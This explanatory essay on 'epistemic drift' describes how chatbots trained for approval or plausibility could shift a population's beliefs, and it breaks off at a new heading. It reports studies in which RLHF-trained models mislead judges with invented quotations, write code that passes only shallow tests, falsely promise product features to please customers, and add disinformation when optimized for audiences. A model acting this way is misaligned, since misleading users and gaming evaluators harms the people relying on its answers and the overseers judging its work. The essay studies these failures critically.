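# Epistemic drift: how AI that aims at plausibility could shift what a society believes

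## What epistemic drift is and how it differs from individual misinformation

Epistemic drift is a gradual shift of a population's shared beliefs away from the truth, caused by many small influences pushing the same way. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge. A shared belief is what a population as a whole believes about a question, such as the average guess at the unemployment rate or the percentage of people who think unemployment is rising. A shared belief can move without any one person changing their mind by much.

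Concern about drift has grown with the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to judge between, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that this makes judging optional. AI text also reaches people who never open a chatbot. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 per cent of published US news articles. Researchers disagree about whether language models have changed what whole populations believe, and some expect the models to move beliefs towards the truth.

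### Truth, plausibility and calibration

Suppose a hotel receptionist tells guests how long it takes to walk to the railway station. The true answer is twenty-two minutes, whatever anyone believes. An answer's plausibility is how likely a guest is to accept it. "About fifteen minutes" is very plausible because the station looks close on the map and guests would like it to be close. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are true. If the receptionist says "I'm ninety per cent sure" when giving each of a hundred answers and ninety are right, the receptionist is well calibrated, even though ten guests got a wrong answer.

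Guests who miss their trains rarely come back to complain, so the receptionist mostly sees how they react at the desk. "About fifteen" gets a nod, while "twenty-two" gets a frown and a request for a taxi. After some months of adjusting to these reactions, the receptionist's answers and confidence depend on what guests accept and no longer on the length of the walk. A source like this is calibrated to plausibility. This stretches the technical sense of calibration a little, because the source's confidence matches the chance that a listener will accept the answer rather than the chance that it is correct.

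Most of the receptionist's answers may still be right, because guests readily accept true answers and nobody would believe "two minutes". In everyday life, plausible answers are usually true, so such a source stays useful and keeps its customers. On the minority of questions where the plausible answer is false, the errors all lean the same way, and every guest is told that the walk is shorter than it is.

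### Text prediction and human preferences

Developers build a language model in broadly two stages, first training it to predict text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer, which may include answers that merely sound right.

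The first stage already ties the output to frequency rather than fact. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) points out that statements that appear often in the training text are more likely to appear in answers. Reliable text repeats many true things, so answers to common questions with clear answers are usually correct. The same process produces errors when the answer is complicated or recent, or when the most common statement is wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and hold that nothing inside the model separates a true continuation from a false one, since both are draws from the same distribution. They coin "Epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation.

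That claim is about how a model arrives at its answers, so it is limited evidence about whether they are reliable. A thermometer can be accurate without any concept of temperature. Marchal and colleagues draw on a tradition in the theory of knowledge which holds that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably. Developers can also reward accuracy directly, for example by scoring a model on whether the works it cites exist. So the design of language models only makes drift possible. Whether it happens depends on where the answers are wrong and whether the errors lean the same way.

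### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Long before chatbots, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* described the bullshitter, a speaker who doesn't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to care, Frankfurt argues, because lying requires thinking you know the truth, and lying well requires fitting the falsehood to the facts around it. His example of a bullshitter is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about a blessed country and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to see a patriot, and has no wish to mislead them about American history and no great interest in telling them the truth about it.

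Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made. A liar tries to insert one falsehood at a particular point in a person's beliefs, whereas the bullshitter's focus is "panoramic rather than particular" and includes the surrounding context. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the liar at least responds to the facts, while someone who ignores them for long enough can lose the habit of attending to them.

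Philosophers still disagree about whether indifference to truth defines bullshit, as Frankfurt held. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. One objection is that a person can bullshit while taking care to say only true things, as when a politician dodges a question by reciting safe facts. That objection is about what the word "bullshit" means, and indifference to truth is a recognisable condition whether or not the word requires it.

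The label fits language models only in part. Wachter and colleagues accept it for a bare text predictor, setting aside whether a machine can have intentions. But the chatbots that people use have been trained further, partly for accuracy and partly for helpfulness, safety and commercial appeal, so truth is one of several targets. Wachter and colleagues propose the term "careless speech" for text that a reader would reasonably take as factual but that lacks due care for truth, and they attribute the carelessness to decisions by the companies that design the systems. Careless speech includes plain errors, but also answers that rely on a single school of thought, are correct but omit vital context, or give no sign of how uncertain the matter is. They think these subtle faults pose a greater risk than glaring inventions because only an expert would notice them.

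Frankfurt's orator has a motive, but drift can happen without one. The hotel receptionist is honest and means to help. Drift happens when many people consult a source, some process keeps the answers they accept, and the acceptable answers to certain questions differ from the true ones in a consistent direction. The company behind a chatbot may want accuracy, and its raters may pick in good faith the answer that seems best to them. Somebody could exploit this process by planting false text where an AI system will retrieve it, but catching that person would not stop the drift.

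### Five differences from misinformation

Individual misinformation is a particular false claim that misleads particular people. Wachter and colleagues give an example from December 2023, when someone asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted. The chatbot described a political scandal that had not happened and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, which it had mixed together. A person who believed the reply held one false belief and could have found the error by opening the link.

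Wachter and colleagues call this immediate harm "the harm of being misinformed". They distinguish it from a slower, collective harm that is hard to measure at any given moment and builds up as people repeat careless speech and developers train new models on it. Epistemic drift is a harm of this second kind. It differs from individual misinformation in five ways.

| | Individual misinformation | Epistemic drift |
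|---|---|---|
| Unit | A false claim and the people who believe it | The belief of a population, as an average or as the share holding each answer |
| Size of each effect | Often large for the person concerned | Usually too small for the person to notice |
| Direction of errors | Any; separate falsehoods can pull opposite ways | The same for most people, so the errors add up |
| Intent | Present in some cases, absent in others | Not required |
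| Checking single claims | Can catch it | Often misses it |

Intent separates drift from misinformation less clearly than the other differences do. Falsehood that somebody spreads on purpose is usually called *disinformation*, and plenty of misinformation is spread without that purpose. For example, *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, treats hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, as inaccuracies that can arise with no human intent to deceive. But it always makes sense to ask who started a particular falsehood and why, whereas drift may not have been started by anyone.

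The last row matters most in practice, because societies mainly defend themselves against falsehood one claim at a time. A fact-checker compares a statement with the record and passes or fails it. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about ethics almost entirely from Western philosophers, the kind of narrowness Wachter and colleagues have in mind. Every sentence could pass a fact-check, but everyone who read many of its answers would come away with the same wrong idea of what the world's thinkers have held.

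Epistemic drift and individual misinformation can overlap. A thousand separate false claims that all exaggerate the same danger will shift the shared belief about that danger, and the result is drift caused by misinformation. A single viral hoax that convinces half a country overnight also shifts a shared belief, but it does so suddenly, and fact-checkers know what to look for. Drift can even occur while individuals become better informed.

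### When people improve and the average gets worse

Suppose a million people each estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. A typical person is then off by about 20 (the root-mean-square error). The average of all the estimates is off by only about 0.02 (20 divided by the square root of a million), because the overestimates and underestimates almost cancel out.

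Now all of them consult the same source. It is a good one, and it narrows the spread of their estimates from 20 to 5. It also moves everybody 2 units too high. Write *b* for the push that everyone shares, *σ* for the personal scatter that remains and *n* for the number of people. Then:

typical error of one person = √(*b*² + *σ*²)

typical error of the average = √(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

For one person this gives √(4 + 25), or about 5.4, down from 20. For the average it gives √(4 + 25/1,000,000), which is 2 to four decimal places, up from 0.02. The shared belief became a hundred times less accurate even though individuals became nearly four times more accurate. Averaging shrinks the scatter by a factor of a thousand but does not reduce the push. Statisticians call mistakes that point the same way across people correlated errors, and averaging over more people does not remove them.

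The effect holds for a wide range of numbers. With the same two spreads, any shared push between about 0.02 and 19.4 makes individuals more accurate and the average less accurate. Even if only one person in a hundred consults the source, the average moves by 0.02, as much as its original error. If another 5 per cent of the population starts using the source each year, the average rises by 0.1 a year for twenty years, while each new user sees only that their own estimates have improved.

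A person who wants the figure for private use is better off, but decisions that depend on the aggregate, such as votes, get worse. Suppose the million people vote on whether the quantity is above 101, and their estimates follow a bell curve. Beforehand, 52 per cent correctly answer no, but afterwards 58 per cent wrongly answer yes.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that everybody uses the same source, or sources with the same lean. If people divided themselves equally among several sources whose errors were unrelated, those errors would partly cancel. With four sources, each typically out by 2, the average would typically be out by 1. It would take ten thousand such sources to get back to 0.02. The second assumption is that the crowd began with no shared error, which favours the crowd, since people read the same newspapers and pick up the same prejudices. Had they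 all started 10 units too high, a source that left them 2 units too high would have improved the collective belief as well as the individual ones. The arithmetic proves that individual accuracy can rise while collective accuracy falls. Whether AI systems have caused this depends on how wrong people already were, and in which direction.

Checking single claims is therefore a weak test for drift. In the same example, one person's estimate after consulting the source might be 99 or 106, and we can't tell the shared push of 2 from the ordinary scatter of 5 by looking at that estimate alone. The average of 25 people's estimates has a scatter of only 1, so the push begins to show. A few hundred estimates would put it beyond doubt, provided that somebody knows the true value is 100.

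### How others use the phrase

"Epistemic drift" has no settled meaning, and several writers used it in 2026 to mean different things. *The role of epistemic drift in online civic discourse about science*, a review Lewandowsky and Garcia published that January, uses it for a change in what people mean by honesty and in how they think one arrives at truth. Some people consider a speaker honest for sincerely stating a belief, even a mistaken one, while others require accuracy and evidence. Lewandowsky and Garcia argue, partly from a study of speeches in the US Congress, that politicians in western democracies have moved from evidence towards sincerity and intuition. They use the distinction to help explain why most surveys during Donald Trump's first term found that his voters considered him honest by about three to one, despite a count of more than 30,000 false or misleading statements. Frankfurt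 had described much the same shift from correctness to sincerity, and thought sincerity a poor substitute because people aren't especially good at knowing the truth about themselves.

A drift in the standard by which people judge claims could cause their beliefs to drift too. In nearly four million tweets by members of Congress, the language of sincerity was associated with links to less reliable websites, weakly for Democrats and more strongly for Republicans, although Lewandowsky and Garcia consider the direction of causation unresolved. But a population could keep a strict standard of evidence and still end up wrong if the source it relied on were biased.

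Other work concerns individual users. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines "cognitive drift" as gradual, systematic change in a person's beliefs and confidence over repeated exchanges with an AI system, and gives growing acceptance of conspiracy theories as one example. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) uses the term "epistemic drift" for a similar effect, in which a fluent, fast-moving chat encourages a user to absorb answers without examining them. If such changes moved some users towards a belief and others away from it, the population's average belief could stay the same.

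In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an article on the website Tech Policy Press, Kinne (2026) describes drift in the model itself. Kinne was responding to a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which split AI errors into a consistent part and a scattered part, much as the formulas above do, and found that scatter dominates as tasks get harder. Kinne objects that the method needs a known right answer, and so cannot detect a model whose outputs pass every standard check while moving steadily away from reality. This could happen, but Kinne gives no measured case of it. The closest evidence in the article is a finding that 43 per cent of recalls of AI medical devices cleared by US regulators came within a year of authorisation, and those faults may have been there from the start. Kinne also founded VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting this sort of drift, and so has a stake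 in the problem. A population's beliefs can drift even if the model doesn't change, as long as the model has a small, constant bias and more and more people use it.

Marchal and colleagues come closest to using "epistemic drift" in the sense that matters here, but they use the phrase only once, in quotation marks in their abstract, for a danger of poorly aligned AI agents. They never define it, though they do define an "epistemic AI agent" as an entity that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the information environment around it. They have in mind future systems that run experiments, report news, teach or reorganise archives by themselves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models are epistemic agents at all, since on their account the models form no beliefs. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Marchal and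 colleagues set aside the question of belief and define agency by a system's effects on its surroundings, and drift depends on those effects too.

Their catalogue of risks divides along the same line as the comparison with misinformation. Misinformation appears among the risks to individuals, beside the loss of thinking skills and the narrowing of what a person comes across. Three further risks belong to society as a whole:

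- *Epistemic distortion and manipulation.* AI agents learn from an environment that other agents have filled. One of them, compiling a report on market sentiment, picks up a fictional story that a company is about to collapse; it reports the story as news, and other systems repeat it. Agents could also produce what looks like several independent sources and is not.
- *Collective cognitive atrophy.* New information outruns anyone's capacity to verify it, until people depend on AI in fields that they can no longer follow.
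- *Epistemic homogenization.* Agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence.

Distortion is the closest to drift itself. Homogenization would produce the correlated errors that drift needs, and atrophy would make people less able to notice the drift. All three are hypothetical scenarios from Marchal and colleagues, so they show how drift could happen but are not evidence that it has.

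From here on, "epistemic drift" refers to a shift in the beliefs of a population. A shift in how people judge honesty, in one user's thinking, or in a model's outputs may cause epistemic drift but does not count as drift itself. The definition also requires a ground truth, an independently established answer to measure beliefs against. Without one, an observer could watch opinion change for years and be unable to tell whether it was moving toward the truth or away from it.

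## The view that AI is trained to sound right

The hotel receptionist's answers went wrong because the only feedback available was nods and frowns at the desk. On one view, developers unintentionally put language models in much the same position. Each stage of development rewards something that usually accompanies truth: first likely wording, then exam marks, then a rater's approval. When the rewarded answer isn't the true one, training moves the model towards the rewarded answer. This is hard to dispute as a description of incentives, but it is less clear how often the incentives lead to errors in practice, and whether those errors tend in the same direction, as they must to cause drift.

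### Text prediction and facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

A model can learn spelling from text because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model has nothing to generalise from when the training text lacks the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors of this kind follow from the training objective even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing with a quiz. The quiz mixes valid statements with randomly chosen plausible falsehoods, half and half, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as a contestant: a statement counts as "valid"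 if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of quiz mistakes) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is small in a model that predicts text well. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only guess on the quiz, so half its answers are wrong and twice its error rate is 1. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and almost every such date that the model produces will be false.

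Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good text predictors should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of falsehoods after the first stage of training should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Similarly, when a birdwatcher's notebook is full of species seen only once, many more species are probably missing from it.

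These falsehoods do little to cause drift, because they are scattered. A model asked three times for the same person's birthday gave three unrelated dates, and across many people such errors mostly cancel out. Errors matter more for shared belief when the training text repeats the same mistake many times. Kalai and colleagues also include this source of error, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", but they add that later training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. So the first stage of training explains invented birthdays and book titles better than it explains how a whole population could come to share the same false belief.

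### Full marks for a lucky guess

Developers compare their models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing gives a higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

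Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, which is −1.8, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty from a confidence target *t*, which the test would state openly in each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). With confidence *p*, answering pays when

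*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

and this simplifies to *p* > *t*. A target of 50 per cent implies a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent a penalty of 9.

The scoring rule can determine which of two models ranks higher on a test. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 12 more right and 28 wrong on average, and scores 72, so it ranks higher despite giving 28 false answers. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first model still scores 60 and the second scores −12.

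Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented material. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change the incentive to guess while the main tests reward it.

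Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so they know how developers use these tests. But they offer a proof about incentives and a survey of marking schemes, not an experiment that trained the same model under both schemes and counted the falsehoods. Their argument also does not establish that AI aims at plausibility, because under right-or-wrong marking the guess that scores best on average is the one most likely to be true. This kind of scoring removes expressions of doubt from a model's answers without pulling the answers away from the facts.

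That can still matter for a population, because if a chatbot gives everybody the same confident guess and the guess is wrong, they all share the same error.

### Approval as the target

The argument is strongest for RLHF, where the reward is based on human judgement. Raters cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through what the raters noticed.

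Suppose, for illustration, that hurried raters approve 90 per cent of correct answers, 60 per cent of wrong answers that come with a good argument, and 40 per cent of honest admissions of doubt. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected approval rate of 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.3*p*. This is higher than the 0.4 for admitting doubt, even when *p* is zero. Training can raise the score further by making answers right more often or by making wrong ones more persuasive, so that raters approve more than 60 per cent of them, and it will favour whichever improvement is easier to find.

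In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story (around 5,000 tokens) and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Everyone judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

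RLHF raised the judges' approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the stories and 14.3 on the programs, while the share of correct work barely changed. The judges' error rate also rose, from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on the programs and from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on the stories with a reward model built for that task. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

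This falls well short of proving that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, although researchers often cited it as proof. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. It was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward only how the argument sounded. The model under training was given the stories, but the code cut them so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

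They then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, and the gap between reward and truth disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and did not become more misleading. They reran only one of the three set-ups, the one whose reward model was trained on general human preferences, and did not repeat the trials with human judges. The programming result may be more reliable, although the code for that experiment also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

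Wen and colleagues replied, in a passage printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, so a reward model that isn't shown the story is a fair imitation of them. The reply has some force for a rater who has three minutes to check a long report, but it doesn't explain why a developer would train a model to answer questions about text it cannot see. In the invented example above, this corresponds to a set-up where *p* was nearly impossible to raise, so the model could improve only by becoming more persuasive. Once the model was able to find the correct answers, the same kind of training taught it to give them.

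Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems. They note that the feedback in those cases came from users, not from paid raters told to look for errors. This matters because a user who clicks a thumbs-up may be rating how pleasant the answer was.

### Measuring indifference to the truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied training for user satisfaction directly. They wanted to separate a model that is mistaken from one that has stopped reporting what it has information about, which is close to Frankfurt's line between the honest speaker and the bullshitter. So they compared what a model asserts with the probability it assigns. For each statement, let *p* be the model's own probability that the statement is true, which they read from its answer to a multiple-choice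 question, and let *y* be 1 if the model claims in its reply that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|, where *r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

In this formula, *μ*₁ is the average probability for statements the model labels true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it labels false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and *q* is the share of statements labeled true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation.

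If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements, then asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, *r* is −0.99 but the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar tracks the truth in order to say the opposite. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its probabilities.

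The main experiment was a simulated shop. A customer asked an assistant for a product with a certain feature. For the cheapest item, the assistant's data showed that the item had the feature, or lacked it, or said nothing either way. Liang and colleagues ran 1,200 scenarios of each kind and compared small Llama models, open models from Meta, before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. For one of the models, Llama-3-8b, the assistant told the customer that the item had the feature in these percentages of cases:

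| What the assistant's data showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Averaged over the three conditions, the assistant promised the feature 40 per cent of the time before training and 83 per cent afterwards. Drift requires errors that lean one way, and these all lean towards what the customer hoped for, so they would not cancel out across customers. After training, more than 80 per cent of the replies received the top satisfaction score, a 48 per cent increase.

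The model's multiple-choice answers still reflected the data on which items had the feature, so it had not lost that information, but its replies to the customer had largely stopped reflecting it. The training also increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering became the most damaging of the four habits that Liang and colleagues tracked, and its harm to customers' choices nearly doubled.

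This experiment was designed to put truth and approval in conflict. Customers could see only the price, and the training rewarded their satisfaction before they had used the product. On two broader sets of questions, covering many kinds of advice and political topics, the misleading habits rose by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. A language model labelled the replies because the study needed so many verdicts. Liang and colleagues found that its labels matched the majority verdict of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, although the judges often disagreed with one another.

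Results from the researchers' proposed remedy support their diagnosis. *Machine Bullshit* reports on its project page that misleading behaviour falls sharply if raters see a simulation of what happened next before rating. In the hotel example, this would mean asking guests about the receptionist after they had walked to the station.

### Competing for an audience

Approval also shapes AI text after a model's release, when companies, campaigns and influencers keep whatever wording works. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. An audience of 20 invented characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version also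 on the reasons the audience gave. They then used a stronger model to check new messages for false or harmful content.

Their summary reports that a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. Results for a single method, the one that included the audience's reasons, are easier to interpret:

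| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model (points) | Messages with false content, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91 → 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70 → 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation is a rise from under 2 posts in a hundred to under 5. In the other model, the same training on the same task reduced disinformation by more than a quarter. Some of the errors were also small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. Others were inventions, such as the claim that a watch case was "made of silicone" when the product description did not mention the material.

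Even so, false content rose in five of these six comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. People also shared the artificial audience's taste to some extent. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions from Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). The experiment supports the claim that selection by an audience that can't check the facts tends to let in somewhat more falsehood, though most of what it selects is still accurate.

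### Epistemia and the missing check

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem has a more basic cause than the reward used in training. They use the term "epistemia" for plausibility taking the place of evaluation, and apply it to both the machine and its user. They compare human judgement with text generation in seven stages and find a difference at each. The most relevant here is in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A person can notice a conflict between two beliefs, feel unsure and hold back. They argue that a language model has no such monitor, and that when it produces the words "I'm not sure", those words are just a likely continuation of the text and don't report any inner signal.

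People normally treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject, which is a fair rule of thumb in human conversation. In one mock trial, jurors rated the more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. But a chatbot writes fluently and confidently whether or not its answer is sound. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore expect the problem to grow as models improve. They hold that it persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm, in their view, is that nobody evaluated them.

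The claim about the machine is too strong. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's internal activity, or its answers to questions about its own confidence, helped predict whether its statements were correct. The shop experiment depends on the same kind of signal. After RLHF, the model's replies did not follow the data, though its probabilities still did. A language model may lack anything like human doubt, but it contains information about its own reliability, and training can either bring that information into its replies or keep it out.

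The check is imperfect. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which the university asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each chatbot produced true and false statements and then had to verify them, and none did so with complete consistency.

The claim about users is more durable, but it concerns a different harm. If a population accepted accurate answers without evaluating them, its beliefs would move towards the truth, but people would struggle to notice if the answers later became worse. Epistemia could therefore explain why drift goes unnoticed, but it is not by itself evidence that drift is happening.

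### Checkable tasks, retrieval and credit for abstaining

One way developers can tie the reward more closely to the truth is to train on tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that must pass tests or sums with known answers. Style then has no effect on the reward. But the protection depends on how thorough the check is. Wen and colleagues, in the programming half of their experiment, based the reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, whereas the full set averaged 34. The models got better at passing those two tests but barely improved on the full set.

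Models trained to reason step by step can also check some of their work as they go, which helps most when the steps lead to a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. But reasoning does not guarantee candour. When Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to reason before giving advice, the models used more empty rhetoric and more paltering.

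A second remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and answers from them. This works well for rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three invented one, and none had searched the web. Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucination. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, or help with mistakes in counting the letters in a word. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that attaching documents makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", but users still end up with true beliefs if the answers reliably match good documents, and links give them something to check. The objection applies best to answers that their links do not support.

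The third remedy is to change the marking, as in the scheme with penalties. Some school and university entrance exams have used this kind of marking for years, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating a confidence target also lets an auditor test a model's honesty by raising the target from 50 to 75 to 90 per cent and checking whether the model withholds more of its doubtful answers each time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer.

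It is hard to get people to want this scheme. A developer that adopts it alone will score worse on every test that still uses the old marking, so Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change together. Customers may be harder to persuade than test designers. In the shop experiment, satisfaction rose as the assistant stopped admitting that it lacked information.

### How often the answers are right

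Scores on hard questions with known answers have risen quickly. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. Later models score several times higher. A system with no connection to the truth could not have improved that much.

Still, the exam is one of the nine tests that Kalai and colleagues list as giving no credit for abstaining. A model's score would be the same whether it missed the remaining marks by admitting ignorance or by confidently stating falsehoods. That difference matters more for drift than the score does.

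News is harder, because the facts are recent and the right answer often depends on context. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the percentages describe the systems of mid-2025. The ranking of the faults may last longer, because readers can easily see whether an answer cites a source, but few open the source to check that it supports the answer.

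### Where the plausible answer and the true one separate

A system can aim at approval and still be right most of the time. Suppose 95 per cent of the items in a shop have the feature that customers ask for. Based on the shop experiment's percentages for Llama-3-8b when it had the relevant data, the assistant would answer correctly in about 86 per cent of cases before RLHF and 94 per cent afterwards. Training it to please would make it more accurate because the pleasing answer is usually true in that shop. The trained assistant would be more accurate in any shop where more than about 78 per cent of the items have the feature. But for items without it, the share of correct answers falls from 62 to 26 per cent, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

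A model's errors depend on the kind of question. On obscure facts, a model may invent an answer because its training text contained too little, but these inventions don't lean in any one direction, and a search usually corrects them. When the listener hopes for a particular answer, such as that a product will do the job, errors lean towards that answer, and they do so more strongly the more the model's reward depends on the listener's immediate satisfaction.

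The remaining questions are ones that most people get wrong in the same way. Later training presumably removed so many conspiracy theories and famous myths because raters recognised them and marked them down, but raters can't recognise an error they share. If a false belief is common in the training text, among the raters and among the users, then the model is likely to give the wrong answer, the raters approve it and no users complain.

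## The view that feedback between people and AI fixes shared errors in place

On the feedback view, a false belief becomes harder to correct over time once people and AI models share it. A chatbot repeats the belief, people grow surer of it and write it down, and developers train the next model on what those people wrote. The feared result is lock-in, where a confident false belief dominates and new evidence no longer changes it. Mathematical models show that lock-in can happen, and experiments have confirmed some of the steps towards it. Whether it would happen in practice depends on how much people and AI systems rely on each other's claims and how much they learn from other sources.

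### Echoes counted as fresh evidence

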